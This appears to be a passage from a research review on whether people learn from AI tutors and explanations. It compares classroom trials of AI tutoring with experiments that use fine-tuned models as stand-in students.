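- *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports that people solved more problems while they had AI help. Once they lost it, they solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for people who had never had it.
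- Management consultants did better data-science work with GPT-4, in an experiment by Wiles and colleagues that *Verification Learning Theory* cites. Afterwards they knew no more than consultants who had used ordinary online resources.

It also matters whether the test is supervised. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compares how students did on mathematics problems that AI tools can easily solve and on problems they can't, before and after the release of ChatGPT. The odds of a correct answer to the first kind, relative to the second, rose by 85% on unsupervised tests but fell by a comparable amount on supervised ones. Students probably used AI during the unsupervised tests, so anyone who looked only at those would have concluded that students were remembering more.

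### Three trials in real courses

Three trials in 2026 tested AI tutors or other AI teaching tools in real courses, and all three found gains, though of very different sizes. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) describes the first, Google's eight-week trial of its own product with 1,763 students in 12 schools. In about half of their mathematics lessons, teachers used a version of Gemini that mostly asks guiding questions and gave a direct solution in only 2% of its messages. Scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations compared with the control group, which Google equates with more than a year of ordinary progress. The technical report, *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), gives a p-value of 0.029 for this result. Students who were already stronger in mathematics gained the most.

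The second study, *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), followed students in 18 Tennessee middle schools over two years. Students in some grades practised on Khan Academy, an online learning platform, with an AI tutor that gave hints but withheld answers. They gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations per school year, roughly what earlier research on the platform without AI would predict. Almost all tried the tutor at least once, but they messaged it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake, and 14.5% of their messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

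The third trial, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), tested AI tools that instructors had designed. It compared the change from past results in classes with the tools to the change in classes without them. The tools raised scores by 0.32 standard deviations, mostly on supervised pen-and-paper exams. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.06 to 0.59.

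These trials differ in too many ways to isolate what makes a tutor work. In Sierra Leone teachers built their lessons around the tutor, while in Tennessee students had to decide to ask for help. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller effect of structure. The most encouraging results on a delayed test came when AI help was built into exercises that students had to master, though those gains were only marginally significant.

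None of the trials tests whether an AI system can teach people something that no human knows. The students learned fractions and other established material that a good teacher could also have explained. *StudentBench* (2026) compares AI and human tutors directly and finds that they produced equivalent gains on the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate study. In such cases, the advantage of an AI tutor is that it is cheap and always available.

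### How people and model students differ

The grandmasters saw four solved puzzles for each concept. Student models are usually fine-tuned on thousands of examples, or 800,000 in DeepSeek's case. But models can also learn in other ways. In the study by Saha and colleagues, LLaMA-7B improved with ten explained questions in its prompt, which is closer to the grandmasters' four. The grandmasters also had decades of experience, so the comparison is little help in estimating how many examples a beginner would need. Counts from fine-tuning experiments can't be applied to people either.

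People and models differ more fundamentally in memory. A model's weights don't change until someone trains it again, so a test right after fine-tuning is as good as one a year later. People forget gradually, and their later scores can contradict their earlier ones, so experiments with model students can't show how much a person will remember.

Researchers can also test the same model with and without an explanation, which is how they calculate both task gain and simulation gain. A person can't forget an explanation on demand, so human studies need a separate group that doesn't see it. Without such a group, the four grandmasters' results are hard to interpret.

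Both AI systems and people can benefit from errors, but in different ways. The AI students in the experiments by Yu and colleagues imitated wrong solutions as if they were right and kept almost all of the benefit. People seem to benefit when they know that an example is wrong and have to correct it. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, had people learn how two simulated robots choose their routes. Correcting a robot's wrong moves and explaining their reasoning appeared to help people remember how the robot behaved. Narayan cites similar results from classrooms, including one in which children who explained and corrected mistakes about decimals did better on a delayed test. These results don't suggest that people would learn from mistakes nobody had pointed out, and people couldn't use the scrambled text from which the manatee students apparently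 recovered intermediate results.

People should have an advantage because they can ask questions. A student model being fine-tuned gets the same text whether or not it has understood the previous line. On-policy distillation is closer to a conversation because the teacher responds to what the student has written, but the student still can't ask why. The Tennessee trial shows that being able to ask questions helps people little if they don't do it.

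Whether people learn from an AI system depends partly on motivation, which has no real equivalent in a model student. Fine-tuning applies every training example, interesting or not, whereas a person can skip a problem or let the chatbot solve it. Experiments with models therefore leave out what Oreopoulos and Low consider the main obstacle in their trial. An explanation that works well for a model may fail with people because few of them read it.

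People are probably much less susceptible to hidden signals, because they share no weights with the model that wrote the text. But they might still pick up faint clues in ordinary prose, like those that seem to have passed some preferences between unrelated models.

Hidden signals also matter when a machine student is used as a filter. AlphaZero's student was an earlier version of its teacher and trained on the teacher's full probabilities. By the theorem of Cloud and colleagues, such a student may move towards its teacher whatever the examples are about. Comparing it with students trained on random positions is a good safeguard, because the same effect would have applied to them.

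### When a model can stand in for a person

Models acting as students are most useful for finding faults in an explanation before people see it. If a model can get the answer from an explanation without seeing the question, a person probably can too. An explanation that leads several different models to the same wrong answer may also mislead people, and at least deserves a closer look.

Tests on models are less reliable for choosing the explanation that will help people most. In the experiment by Pruthi and colleagues, the marked words that taught models best gave crowdworkers no measurable advantage over words marked at random. In the study by Pal and colleagues, 15 researchers preferred the traces that transferred well between models, but they only rated the traces. Pal and colleagues say they didn't ask participants to do more because the medical calculations required expertise that many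 of them lacked.

The grandmaster study is the best example so far of a machine student choosing lessons for people, but it can't show how well the choice worked. The grandmasters saw only concepts that had passed the filter, and they improved on 8 of 13. They might have learned the rejected concepts equally well, in which case the filter would have saved them no time.
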